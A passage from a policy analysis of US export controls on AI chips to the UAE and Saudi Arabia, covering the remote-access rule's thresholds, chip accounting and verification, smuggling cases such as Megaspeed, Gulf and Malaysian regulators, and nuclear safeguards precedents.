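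Several law firms that advise chip suppliers and data centres doubt parts of the rule or think it demands too much. WilmerHale questions whether BIS has the legal authority to restrict a service that a foreign company sells using chips it already owns. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it power over remote access, which suggests it thought it needed a new law. Congress hasn't passed the bill. BIS has a stronger legal case for requiring exporters to screen before a sale, since it has long regulated the sale of goods according to their use. If a court rejected only the control on changes of use, operators could take on new Chinese tenants once their chips had arrived, but would have to answer questions about those tenants when they ordered more chips.

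The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. WilmerHale sees this as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue it. BIS now has to interpret and enforce a text that other officials wrote, which may explain some of the rule's unresolved questions.

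WilmerHale also calls the threshold "notably low". The Diffusion Rule would have let a customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the threshold. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects operators to have trouble measuring each customer's share across linked sites, and warns that existing contracts may not entitle operators to the information they need. Data centres often move work between machines automatically, so a customer may not have a fixed set of chips to add up.

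For anyone who wants tighter controls, however, the threshold is high enough to leave gaps. It limits how much hardware a customer can use at once but not for how long. A Chinese company could rent 758 H100s, one fewer than the number that needs a licence, and run them for a year. If they averaged 40% of their peak speed on 16-bit numbers, they would perform:

758 × 989 trillion × 0.4 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 9.4 × 10²⁴ operations

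That is just below 10²⁵, the amount of training computation above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. It is far too little to match the largest models of 2026, but enough to train a capable one.

The rule also doesn't cover data centres inside the United States. As National Law Review explains, chips there haven't been exported, so section 744.24 doesn't prevent a Chinese company from renting them. But US authorities can investigate an operator on their own territory more easily than one in Abu Dhabi.

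A customer can also split its rentals among operators. The threshold applies to one data centre or a group of linked ones, so a Shenzhen company could rent 200 Blackwell Ultra processors each from Core42, Microsoft and Humain. If the three sites are not linked, each operator stays at exactly 12 million TPP and needs no licence under section 744.24, while the customer has 36 million in total. The company would have trouble training one large model across the three sites, but it could easily run separate experiments or serve a finished model to its users. Each operator could screen this customer correctly and still not know about the other two contracts. Someone would have to combine the customer records of all three operators to find the total.

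## What is reported, to whom, and how it can be checked

The Commerce Department has published nothing about G42's and Humain's reporting duties beyond the phrase "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and its promise to monitor compliance. It hasn't said how often the companies must report, whether they list individual chips or only totals, or whether an outside party checks the figures before they reach BIS.

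Judging by BIS's other rules, half-yearly inventories are a reasonable guess for the G42 and Humain licences, but no document confirms this. The 2024 data-centre programme and the Diffusion Rule both provided for reports twice a year. The November 2026 rule requires monthly shipment reports for some exports to five countries outside the Gulf.

More is known about another Saudi licence. King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) imported AI chips for its Shaheen III supercomputer under conditions it negotiated individually with BIS. According to *Verifying the Stack* (2026), a paper by the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal, the licence required controls on AI models, screening of end uses and rules for handling data. The Commerce Department also approved Alvarez & Marsal as the site's outside security consultant. The paper recommends that other large projects hire such consultants,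 keep inventories by serial number and recount their hardware periodically. The firm acknowledges that it would profit from this advice, but its account of the KAUST licence's requirements is still the most specific available for the Gulf.

Humain's reporting duties last as long as its licences. G42's duties may have ended in July 2026, when BIS exempted it from licensing, if § 750.7(i) of the EAR applies as its wording suggests.

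### Records that exist anyway

Companies keep records of valuable hardware even if no regulator asks for them. Some of these records also continue when an exporter needs no licence:

| Record | Who has it | What it contains | Does it continue without a licence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial numbers | Chip maker and server maker | Identity of each unit and its first buyer | Yes |
| Sales and shipping papers | Exporter | Product, quantity, date and recipient | Yes |
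| US customs filing | US government | Product, quantity, value and recipient, but no serial numbers | Yes, for goods that leave from the United States |
| Licence file | BIS | Permitted quantity, parties and conditions | No new file |
| Asset list | Data-centre operator | Location and condition of each unit | Yes, but BIS may have no regular access to it |

In its July 2026 Federal Register rule, BIS notes that shipments under License Exception STA still need customs filings, and that exporters must keep records of shipments under licences and License Exceptions for five years. The point about filings doesn't cover chips for G42 and Core42, which can't use STA, but the general customs rules require a filing for most exports worth more than $2,500, with or without a licence. The EAR's record-keeping duties don't depend on a licence either.

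US customs filings cover only goods leaving the United States. If a manufacturer assembles a server in Taiwan and flies it directly to Abu Dhabi, nobody files anything with US customs. Under the licensing system, BIS would have had an application for that server. Since July, BIS may have no record of the server if the buyer is an approved entity, although it can still ask the exporter for the sales documents.

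### Why the licence files are secret

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires the government to withhold licence applications and related information from the public, even in response to a freedom-of-information request, unless the Secretary of Commerce decides that disclosure is in the national interest. The same protection covers requests for advisory opinions, which companies in the UAE use to apply to become approved entities. A separate law protects customs filings from disclosure.

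Congressional committees can obtain the licence information and may publish it if the full committee decides that withholding it would harm the national interest. The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released records showing approvals to sell about 880,000 less advanced chips to Chinese buyers. No committee has released comparable records for the Gulf, so the public has better figures for licensed sales to China than for those to the UAE and Saudi Arabia.

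The secrecy rules bind the US government, so G42 and Humain could publish their own conditions, or give them to their governments, unless a licence condition forbids it. The law doesn't entitle the UAE or Saudi Arabia to see the files, even though the chips are on their territory.

### Six missing chips

Suppose an operator starts the year with 20,000 chips in one data centre. It receives 9,000 more, returns 120 faulty ones to the maker and moves 1,000 to another site. According to its books, it should have:

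20,000 + 9,000 − 120 − 1,000 = 27,880

Its staff then count the chips and find 27,874, so six are missing. If they are Blackwell Ultra processors, they are worth roughly $180,000 and have a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 360,000, or 3% of the threshold in the remote-access rule. Six chips are too few to train a large model, but the operator can't explain where they are, and the same weakness in its procedures might let 600 disappear.

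Several parties have records that bear on the gap:

| Party | Relevant record | Could it notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Serial number of every chip that should be there | Yes, by comparing the list with the count |
| Second site | Number of chips that arrived | Only if it compares its arrivals with the first site's departures |
| Chip maker | Deliveries and returns | Not from sales records alone |
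| BIS, if the operator must report | The figure the operator submits | Only if the report includes the count as well as the books |
| BIS, if the operator needn't report | Perhaps a customs filing | No, unless it investigates |
| Outside auditor | Asset list and access to the building | Yes, if it checks every chip |

There may be an innocent explanation. The operator may have sent 1,006 chips to the second site, or returned 126 to the maker. Staff could also have missed a server that was switched off. The second site and the maker can confirm or rule out the first two from their own records.

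A dishonest operator can make the gap disappear. If it sells six chips and then enters 126 returns instead of 120, its books also show 27,874, and an inspector who counts the chips will find nothing wrong. The false entry can be detected only by asking the maker how many chips came back. The operator could also replace six new chips with six old ones, which would keep the total correct but not the serial numbers.

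An outside inspector will usually check a sample, picking serial numbers from the list and asking to see those chips. If the inspector samples a fraction *f* of the list at random, the chance of finding at least one of *k* missing chips is roughly:

1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

If the inspector checks a sample of 500 of the 27,880 chips, there is about a 10% chance of detecting that six are missing. If 200 are missing, enough to provide 12 million TPP, the chance rises to 97%. At ten seconds per chip, checking the sample takes less than an hour and a half, while checking every chip takes 77 hours. Short visits can therefore detect diversion large enough to matter, if the inspector chooses the sample and the operator can't bring in chips from elsewhere to replace the missing ones.

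The processors are inside servers, so to read their serial numbers an inspector normally has to rely on the operator's software or have the machines opened. It helps if the chip can prove its identity with a secret key stored in its hardware, because an operator can't easily fake that proof.

### Why even a small gap matters

A nuclear plant that processes powders or liquids has to weigh and sample its material because it can't count it, and some of the material sticks to pipes and vessels. For plutonium in reprocessing plants, which extract it from spent fuel, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) expects a measurement error of about 1%. A plant that handles 1,000 kilograms of plutonium a year could therefore have a gap of 10 kilograms between its records and its measurements without any theft. That is more than the 8 kilograms the IAEA uses as the approximate amount needed for a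 bomb, so inspectors have to judge statistically whether a gap is suspicious.

Chips are whole objects, so the expected gap in their accounts is zero, as it is for complete fuel assemblies at a nuclear reactor. With the same 1% margin, the operator in the example could lose 279 chips without attracting attention. If six chips are missing, either the books or the count is wrong, or the chips are gone. The operator knows the serial numbers of the missing units, so it should be able to work out which happened, and an inspector can reasonably insist on an explanation for each one.

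### G42's assurance framework

In February 2026 G42 announced its "intent to develop and implement" an Assurance Compute Framework for its US-made chips. The chips would run inside G42's existing Regulated Technology Environment. The framework would verify where the chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised. G42 also planned to track computing use cryptographically, down to individual tokens, the fragments of text that language models process.

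The information would go into a "common operating picture", a shared view of the chips and their use. G42 promised "structured engagement channels" with regulators, which could mean anything from a live data feed to a regular meeting.

Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who praised the plan before a House committee, called it a voluntary "pilot". In the remarks that Combs reports, he said the shared view "could allow" US policymakers total transparency about G42's clusters, but he did not say which US agency would monitor the data. BIS is part of the Commerce Department, while Helberg works at the State Department.

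G42 hasn't explained how the cryptography would work. A common method is to sign each log entry and include in it a short digest of the previous one, so that changing an old entry breaks the chain. This doesn't prove that the entries were true when written or that the log is complete. If an operator disconnects a server from the logging system, the remaining entries will still pass every test, and the gap will show up only if someone compares the log with a full list of chips. Counting tokens also doesn't reveal whether a tenant in Dubai is working for a client in Shenzhen.

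By August 2026, the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* stated that G42 "is piloting" the system, a common operating picture that gives "US partners" real-time visibility of US chips in the UAE. The US government hasn't publicly confirmed that it receives such data, and "US partners" might mean companies such as Microsoft. The embassy also seems to describe a wider system than Helberg did. He spoke only of G42's clusters, and a system limited to those would leave out chips that Microsoft or Amazon operates in the country.

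Alvarez & Marsal go further, treating the framework as proven and crediting it with two AI models, Jais 2 and Med42. But their paper's references date Jais 2 to December 2025 and Med42 to October 2023, both before G42 announced the framework. The consultants may be thinking of the older Regulated Technology Environment, which some of them helped to design while at another firm. They also write that BIS has called G42's framework a model for future licence conditions, but they don't cite a BIS document. The available evidence supports little more than the existence of a pilot, and that evidence rests on the UAE's word.

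A separate project in Abu Dhabi more directly addresses the problem of having to trust the operator. WAM's *TII joins TRACE as founding collaborator to advance sovereign AI trust* (2026) reports that the Technology Innovation Institute, a government research body, is helping to develop an open standard called TRACE. The hardware signs evidence of which software ran and under which policies, so outsiders can verify it independently. G42 hasn't said that it will use TRACE. Even if it did, the standard would help more with checking how chips are used than with counting them.

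### BIS's capacity to check

BIS can verify a report through an end-use check, in which a US official visits the recipient to see whether the goods are there and being used as the exporter declared. BIS's export control officer in the UAE has to monitor far more than AI chips, because the country is a trading hub through which Iran and others have tried to obtain restricted goods.

BIS hasn't published how many checks it has made at AI data centres in the UAE or Saudi Arabia, what they found or how many staff it has available for them, so outsiders can't tell whether the ongoing monitoring it promised means regular visits or mostly reading reports. There is no public record of a US official counting chips at a G42 or Humain site.

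A licence condition can oblige a company to admit inspectors. Without one, BIS depends more on the cooperation of the company and the host government. It still has some leverage because it can put a company on its Unverified List if it can't confirm that the company is a reliable recipient. Exporters must then get a signed statement from the company, including a promise to cooperate with checks, before shipping it goods that need no licence. G42's April 2027 renewal also gives it a reason to cooperate.

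Alvarez & Marsal report that BIS has asked for a substantial increase in its enforcement budget. They warn that Washington could set conditions that it cannot yet fully verify, and suggest that private consultants could help. Consultants could count chips more often than a small government office could. But if the operator pays them, they may hesitate to report a problem that would lose them the contract. The Commerce Department's right to approve the consultant, which it used at KAUST, reduces this risk but does not remove it.

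### Location verification

Nvidia has begun to require some of the information that BIS stopped collecting through UAE licences. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that on 30 November 2026 the company announced it would require some overseas cloud providers to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that verifies which chips they have and where those chips are. The information is meant for Commerce Department audits. Nvidia will also visit customers after delivery.

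The Standard's *Nvidia to deploy tracking tech, appoint security executives to tighten chip oversight* reports that the requirement applies to "non-US neocloud providers", meaning foreign companies that mainly rent out AI hardware. Core42 and Humain seem to fit that description, though Nvidia hasn't named them. Microsoft's data centres in the UAE would be exempt because the company is American. The tool presumably wouldn't cover Humain's AMD and Qualcomm chips either.

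Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 processors worldwide, about as many as the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE could hold. The Standard writes that the tool lets customers verify their hardware for BIS audits, while TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* says it lets Nvidia verify the hardware. The difference matters because an operator that controls the data could leave out a chip it has sold. TechRadar adds that Nvidia hasn't disclosed any penalties for customers who don't comply.

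One way to verify a chip's location is to send it a message that only that chip can answer correctly, and measure how long the reply takes. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and no signal can be faster. Shanghai is about 6,400 kilometres from Abu Dhabi, so a chip there would need at least this long to answer a server in Abu Dhabi:

2 × 6,400 ÷ 300 ≈ 43 milliseconds

If the reply arrives within 5 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 750 kilometres away. That rules out China, but much of southern Iran is within that distance, so ruling it out would take tighter timing or more servers. The test also wouldn't show whether the 1,000 chips in the ledger example had moved to another building in the same city. The six missing chips would stop responding, but so would chips that were broken or switched off. The operator would then have to explain six specific serial numbers,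 which is more useful than a difference between two totals.

The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would legally require location verification. Alvarez & Marsal reported in July 2026 that it had passed in committee with support from both parties, and there is no sign that it has become law since. Its sponsor wants future chips to require a cryptographic licence that expires unless renewed, but according to the paper, this goes beyond the bill's text. Until Congress acts, Nvidia can change or drop its requirement at any time.

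### Diversion cases in 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI, a research group cited by Alvarez & Marsal, estimated that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is about five times the computing power that G42's November 2025 authorisation would provide if it covers 35,000 single processors. The wide range shows how little anyone can reconstruct from the records. According to The Standard, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said there is no evidence of diversion. However, US prosecutors have brought several cases.

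In 2025, investigators in Texas broke up a group that had replaced Nvidia labels on shipments with those of an invented company, according to The Korea Times. That December, the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty. Customs officers could not have identified the goods from the shipping papers and labels, which the smugglers had falsified, but could have done so by opening the boxes.

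In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people linked to a California server maker with conspiring to send servers worth billions of dollars to China. The indictment alleges that the servers went from the United States to companies in Southeast Asia, where intermediaries repackaged them for Chinese buyers. Alvarez & Marsal says the scheme went undetected for a long time. If the allegations are true, the maker's records correctly showed a sale to a permitted country but did not cover what happened to the servers afterward.

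The best-known case concerns Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips. A New York Times investigation from October 2025 alleged that Megaspeed had either sent chips to China or let Chinese companies use them remotely, without moving the hardware (summarised in Shilov, *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*). Nvidia denied that Megaspeed had ties to China.

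Later reports give much larger sums. *Хуанг каялся, но не сдавался* (Kommersant) cites US media reports, based on intelligence sources, that chips worth at least $7.5 billion had passed through Megaspeed and its Malaysian subsidiary. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) mentions $12 billion in deals, only some of which may have involved chips that went to China. The figures measure different things, and none is an official count of diverted chips.

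The US government has confirmed the main steps of its investigation into Megaspeed. Khaleej Times' *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports following Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department opened the investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June 2025, federal agents visited Megaspeed and Nvidia stopped selling to it. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. Kommersant reports that the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and related companies on a trade blacklist in November 2026. The blacklisting is an official decision, but no court has found that Megaspeed smuggled chips.

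Unnamed sources claim that politics slowed BIS. According to *Nvidia intervened in US probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling*, a Bloomberg report in Hindustan Times, Nvidia's top lawyer called BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, about the case in late summer 2025. In the following weeks, BIS staff had to get Kessler's approval before contacting Nvidia. Later that year, the Justice Department asked BIS to pause its work. BIS said it conducts all enforcement "strictly by the book". Before this, at least five months had passed between the opening of the investigation in 2024 and the visit in June 2025, enough time for an owner to move many servers.

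Records were more useful after someone had found the hardware. *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers* reports that Bloomberg found Blackwell servers in a Shanghai data centre with reported links to a former Megaspeed executive. Gigabyte, which made the servers, then confirmed that it had originally shipped them to a customer in Malaysia, which it didn't name. Its sales records showed where the servers had first gone but had not revealed that they later left Malaysia.

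Malaysia's trade minister responded by urging Nvidia to disclose which companies buy its chips, information that sellers had but his government lacked, so that the government could help prevent illegal re-exports. The Vanguard USA reports that data centres in Malaysia will also have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

As far as the public record shows, none of these cases involves chips approved for G42, Humain or US companies in the UAE. That is only weak evidence that the Gulf conditions work, because the chips arrived recently and investigations can take years. The first announced deliveries under the 2025 arrangements reached Saudi Arabia in late 2025 and the UAE by May 2026. The Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed about two to three years after it began investigating the company.

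## What the UAE and Saudi Arabia can account for themselves

Neither the UAE nor Saudi Arabia is publicly known to have a national compute registry. Neither government has published a count of the AI chips on its territory, and neither is known to require every data centre to declare them. A security agency could keep a registry in secret, and since Iran struck Amazon's data centres in March 2026, both states have had a reason to hide where their computing is. Both already have laws and agencies that record part of what a registry would contain.

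### The UAE's permit system

The main UAE law is *Federal Decree-Law No. (43) of 2021 on the Goods Subject to Non-Proliferation*. It requires companies to have a permit to import, export, re-export, tranship or broker any item on an official schedule. The law applies throughout the country, including the free zones, and covers goods of any origin. If a type of server is on the schedule, a Huawei model needs a permit just as an Nvidia one does. BIS's licence files have narrower coverage.

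The Executive Office for Control and Non-Proliferation (EOCN), which is attached to the foreign ministry, issues the permits. The detailed rules are in the UAE Cabinet's *Cabinet Resolution No. (97) of 2024* (2024). An applicant must have a valid trade licence and, if EOCN asks, provide a certificate identifying the final owner or recipient. EOCN has 20 working days to decide, and no reply by then counts as a refusal. A permit lasts at most 60 days, whereas a BIS licence usually lasts four years. A company that imports servers over a year would have to renew or reapply several times, so EOCN's record of arrivals could be more up to date than a BIS licence file.

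Permit holders can't pass the goods to another company without new authorisation. They must keep records for five years after the permit expires and show them to EOCN on request. EOCN officers can also enter facilities, audit documents and examine the goods. The fine for poor record-keeping is 50,000 to 200,000 dirhams (about $14,000 to $54,000), and even the maximum is less than the price of two Blackwell processors. Moving listed goods without a permit is a crime against state security, punishable by at least one year in prison, a fine of up to a million dirhams, or both.

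### Which servers need a UAE permit

All of this applies only to goods on the schedule, which probably doesn't cover AI chips. The UAE Cabinet's *Schedule of Goods Subject to Control and Non-Proliferation* (2025) follows international control lists, which don't include the US entries for AI chips. Its computer category has no counterpart to 4A090, the US entry for AI servers, and its category for nationally controlled goods contains only armoured vehicles and related equipment. The long electronics category could still contain a special entry for bare AI chips. When BIS praised the UAE's trade controls in the Federal Register, it listed weapons-related goods and "other sensitive items" but didn't name chips.

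The entry most likely to cover AI servers is 4A003, for computers with an adjusted peak performance (APP) above 29 weighted teraflops. A teraflop is a trillion calculations a second. APP counts only calculations on numbers of at least 64 bits, which scientists use for simulations. AI models mostly run on numbers of 4 to 16 bits. For a machine with identical processors that share memory, the formula is:

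APP = weight × number of processors × peak 64-bit teraflops per processor

The weight is 0.9 for "vector processors", which the schedule defines narrowly, and 0.3 for others. It isn't obvious which weight applies to Nvidia's chips, but the answer is the same either way. These figures use Nvidia's published speeds and leave out the general-purpose processors in each machine:

| Machine | 64-bit peak, teraflops | APP at weight 0.3 | APP at weight 0.9 | Above 29? | TPP |
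|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server with eight H100s | 272 | 82 | 245 | Yes | 126,592 |
| Server with eight B300s | 10 | 3 | 9 | No | 432,000 |
| GB300 rack with 72 processors | 100 | 30 | 90 | Yes, if the rack counts as one computer | 4,320,000 |

The B300 server has more than three times the total processing performance (TPP) of the H100 server, yet only the H100 server needs a permit under this entry. Nvidia cut most of the 64-bit speed from its Blackwell Ultra generation to make room for the low-precision arithmetic that AI uses. If EOCN applies the entry literally, its files could list the older H100 servers and omit the B300s that replace them. A GB300 rack barely exceeds the threshold at the lower weight, so a supplier that ships it as separate trays of four AI processors each might not need a permit.

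Another entry covers "neural network integrated circuits". The US control list has the same entry, yet BIS still created 3A090 for AI chips, which suggests that it did not read the existing entry as covering them. EOCN could read the phrase more broadly, though there is no public sign that it does.

The UAE could close the gap quickly, because *Cabinet Resolution No. (156) of 2025* (UAE Cabinet, 2025) lets the foreign minister add goods to the schedule without a new law or a Cabinet vote. He could, for example, adopt the US threshold of 4,800 TPP for chips from every country. The schedule already extends beyond goods for weapons of mass destruction, since it includes armoured cars for moving money.

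Even with an amended schedule, EOCN would have a record of chip movements but not of the total stock. The record would omit chips that arrived before the change, transfers between two halls of the same company, and the scrapping of broken servers. The duty to keep records falls on permit holders, so EOCN would probably need a new rule to make operators declare chips they had imported without a permit. EOCN would also learn who received the hardware but not who rented it. Of the five entries a compute account needs, the amended schedule would provide the quantity, type and holder for new arrivals, and at best the first location, but not the user.

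EOCN has done similar work for chemicals. The UAE Cabinet's *Cabinet Resolution No. (15) of 2022* (2022) makes it responsible for the country's annual declaration of imports and exports of chemicals listed by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. EOCN combines data from federal and local customs authorities for the declaration and supervises visits by international inspectors. An annual chip declaration would need much the same skills, although no international body exists to receive it.

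The decree-law might also restrict what companies tell the United States. Nobody may share a document "related to" listed goods without a permit, unless a UAE court asks for it or EOCN approves its release for a foreign criminal investigation. Read literally, this rule would require Core42 to get EOCN's permission before sending BIS an inventory of its H100 servers. However, the UAE Cabinet's *Cabinet Resolution Regarding the Schedule of Goods Subject to Control and Non-Proliferation* (2025) states that the Arabic text prevails over the English. There is also no evidence that EOCN has ever applied the law this way, and the UAE embassy even advertises that the United States can see the chips in real time. But if relations worsened, the UAE would have a legal basis for stopping the reports.

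### Customs, cybersecurity and AI authorities in the UAE

Customs officials see every declared shipment, whether or not it needs a permit. Importers state the quantity, value and origin of their goods, so the declarations cover both Chinese and American hardware. But customs codes exist mainly for tariffs and trade statistics, and they group AI servers with ordinary computers. An official would have to go through the invoices to count the chips. The published trade figures give only totals by code, which are not detailed enough to produce a chip count.

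The UAE's federal Cybersecurity Council sets security policy, and Abu Dhabi's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council, set up in 2024, guides the emirate's AI policy and investment. Neither is known to require data centres to declare their chips. They may well have figures from planning meetings with G42 and Microsoft, but the companies decide how complete those figures are.

### Saudi Arabia's regulators

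Saudi customs has the same strengths and weaknesses. It is unclear whether the kingdom's import and export controls treat AI chips as a separate category. The Communications, Space and Technology Commission (CST), which regulates telecommunications and data centres, requires companies that sell data-centre services to register. A chip registry could start from that list, with each operator reporting how many chips of each type it has at each site. No requirement to report this is publicly known, and a company that runs a data centre only for itself might not be on the list.

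The Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA) sets national policy on data and AI, which makes it a plausible candidate to run a registry. But it would then be registering its own chips, since Nvidia announced in May 2025 that SDAIA would install up to 5,000 Blackwell processors.

| Body | Must companies declare AI chips to it? | Does this cover every origin? | May it inspect? | Does it publish chip figures? |
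|---|---|---|---|---|
| EOCN (UAE) | Only if the schedule covers the product | Yes | Yes | None known |
| UAE customs | As imported goods, without a separate category | Yes | Yes, at the border | Only broad trade totals |
| UAE cybersecurity and AI councils | No known duty | Not applicable | Unclear for chip counts | None known |
| Saudi customs | As imported goods; any separate category is unclear | Yes | Yes, at the border | Only broad trade totals |
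| CST (Saudi Arabia) | Operators register, but no known duty to list chips | Not applicable | Unclear for chip counts | None known |
| SDAIA (Saudi Arabia) | No known duty | Not applicable | Unclear for chip counts | None known |

### Data embassies

In April 2025 CST published a draft Global AI Hub Law, which would allow foreign law to apply in some data centres on Saudi soil. These are known as "data embassies", and the draft provides for three kinds. A private hub serves only a foreign government, under a treaty with Saudi Arabia. In an extended hub, a company operates under the foreign country's law, also by agreement between the two governments. In a virtual hub, a Saudi-based provider serves customers whose data falls under the law of an approved foreign state.

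The best-known data embassy is Estonia's in Luxembourg, which holds backup copies of Estonian government data. Under the two countries' 2017 agreement, the premises are inviolable, so Luxembourg's officials can't search them. If Saudi Arabia offered similar terms for a private or extended hub with 10,000 AI chips, customs would record the chips' arrival, but a Saudi inspector might have no right to check later whether they were still there. In a virtual hub, the foreign law would apply to customers' data, so Saudi officials should find it easier to count the machines than to find out who uses them.

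Saudi negotiators could avoid most of this by requiring every hub to report its hardware by type and quantity, which needn't reveal anything about the data. Without this requirement, BIS could know more about a hub in Riyadh than the Saudi government does, because US export rules apply to the chips regardless of which country's law governs the hub.

### Malaysia's plan for chip declarations

Malaysia shows how a host state can begin to build such a record, and how little it may know at the start. According to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*, companies need no licence to import AI chips into Malaysia, but since July 2025 they have needed a permit for the export, transit or transhipment of US-made ones. These permits alone can't reveal missing chips, because nobody has a list of arrivals to compare with the chips still in the country.

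Data centres also didn't have to tell the government who their customers were, although people in the industry estimated that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity served the Chinese market. Nvidia required more than the government did, asking its cloud partners for some customer information and limiting their Chinese business to 49%.

On 12 November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, announced that data centres would have to disclose how many AI processors they import and how much electricity they use. The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) reports that he also wanted to know each site's location and the operators and large cloud companies behind it. He said some companies had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported chips and later re-exported them.

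The evidence for the plan consists of the minister's remarks and a written reply to The Star, a Malaysian newspaper. The Digital Ministry is drafting a data-centre bill, which The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) expects in Parliament in 2027, if the government approves it. So the declarations aren't yet law. (The same article dates the export permits to July 2026, which must be a slip, since other reports place them in 2025.)

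In his written reply, Johari limited the duty to processors under US export controls. The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026) quotes him as saying it "will not cover other GPUs". The operator of a Malaysian data hall full of Huawei chips could therefore declare nothing. He also conceded that his ministry didn't yet have details of the operators' Chinese customers.

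Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* doubts that electricity figures can reveal smuggling. An H100 is rated at 700 watts and a B200 at 1,000, so 14 megawatts could power 20,000 H100s or 14,000 B200s, before counting cooling and other equipment. If 200 of the B200s disappeared, consumption would fall by 1.4%, which an operator could easily attribute to lower use that week. Power data can reveal that an operator declared thousands of chips but never switched them on. To find smaller losses, inspectors would need serial numbers and site access, and Johari has promised neither.

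US pressure played a large part. *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports that the 2025 permits followed pressure from Washington to stop chips from reaching China. Johari announced the declarations during the scandal over Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation for diverting chips, and a week before new US restrictions took effect. He offered to confirm information for the US authorities if they asked. The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026) reports that Malaysia told data centres not to host or serve Megaspeed and six related entities when Washington blacklisted them.

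But Malaysia has its own reasons for collecting the power figures. Its 117 approved data-centre projects could together demand about 23,500 megawatts, and the government plans to charge operators for electricity capacity they reserve but don't use. US pressure explains why the data collection plan also includes chips, and probably why it covers only chips under US export controls.

Malaysia's 2025 permits didn't spare it from the US licence requirement of November 2026. Analysts quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (2026) think the requirement could favour American technology companies there. The UAE received much easier terms four months earlier without any known registry. Washington evidently cares more about other things than a host state's chip records, so the Malaysian example gives the Gulf governments little reason to expect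 a reward for keeping them. It does show that a government can impose such a duty on an established industry, or at least announce one, but not how a state would deal with operators it owns.

### A state that audits itself

In the UAE, an honest registry would have to examine G42. The group's chairman, the national security adviser Sheikh Tahnoon, also chairs Abu Dhabi's AI council, and the president and the foreign minister are his brothers. EOCN is attached to the foreign ministry, so an EOCN officer who found 200 servers missing from a Core42 hall would have the legal power to report it, but the report would go to a ministry headed by the chairman's brother.

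Saudi Arabia has the same problem. Its sovereign wealth fund owns Humain, and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who is also prime minister, chairs both. Any Saudi regulator that inspected Humain would ultimately answer to the company's chairman.

For these reasons, a clean report from a national registry would carry limited weight abroad, though they are not evidence that either company has hidden chips. Officials might avoid looking too closely at a powerful company. A regulator with secure funding and a fixed term of office could partly remedy this. The problem is harder if the national leadership itself wants to conceal something, such as military use of the chips or a deal with a Chinese tenant, because no domestic agency could be relied on to report it.

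State ownership also makes records easier to obtain. The Saudi fund can request Humain's asset list and customer contracts through the board, without a new law. Malaysia's trade ministry, by contrast, lacks customer data partly because most operators have confidentiality agreements with their clients, as an analyst told The Star, and companies that only rent out space and power may not know who ultimately uses the computing. A government that wants the figures for its own purposes, such as planning power supplies or preparing for an attack, has little reason to falsify them. Humain's managers might still mislead the fund, but that is a more common problem that auditors know how to look for.

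But ownership gives a state access only to the companies it owns. The UAE doesn't own Microsoft, Amazon or Oracle, and US companies are to run much of the computing on the Abu Dhabi campus. If G42 sells a majority stake to American investors to keep its export status, the UAE will lose some of its access to G42 too. The UAE would need to require these companies by law to declare their chips and allow inspections.

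Ownership makes the numbers easier to collect, but foreign governments would still want to check them against the chip makers' records of deliveries and returns.

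## How nuclear suppliers' conditions gave way to national accounting

In the 1950s the United States exported nuclear fuel and reactors on condition that its own officials could check how buyers used them. By the late 1970s many of those buyers kept national accounts of this material, which an international agency checked. Japan went through every stage of this change. If an exporter's conditions discourage a host state from keeping its own records, the effect should be visible in this history.

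### American inspection rights in Japan

Japan signed its first nuclear agreement with the United States in 1955 and a fuller one in 1958, which "The World and Japan" Database reproduces as *Agreement for Cooperation Between the Government of Japan* (1958). The 1958 agreement allowed Japan to buy or lease enriched uranium for its reactors. The net amount over ten years could not exceed 2,700 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction in most reactors. Uranium that Japan returned, or transferred to another country with US approval, didn't count towards the limit.

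US officials could review reactor designs, require operating records and reports, visit any place necessary to account for the material, and take their own measurements. Japan also needed American consent to send material to a third country or to reprocess spent fuel, which separates out the plutonium. If Japan broke the terms and didn't correct the breach, the United States could demand everything back. These conditions applied to plutonium made from American fuel as well as to the fuel itself.

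Japanese operators had to do more accounting under these conditions, because inspectors needed records to compare with the fuel in storage. But the conditions covered only material with an American connection. They did not apply when both the uranium and the reactor came from other suppliers.

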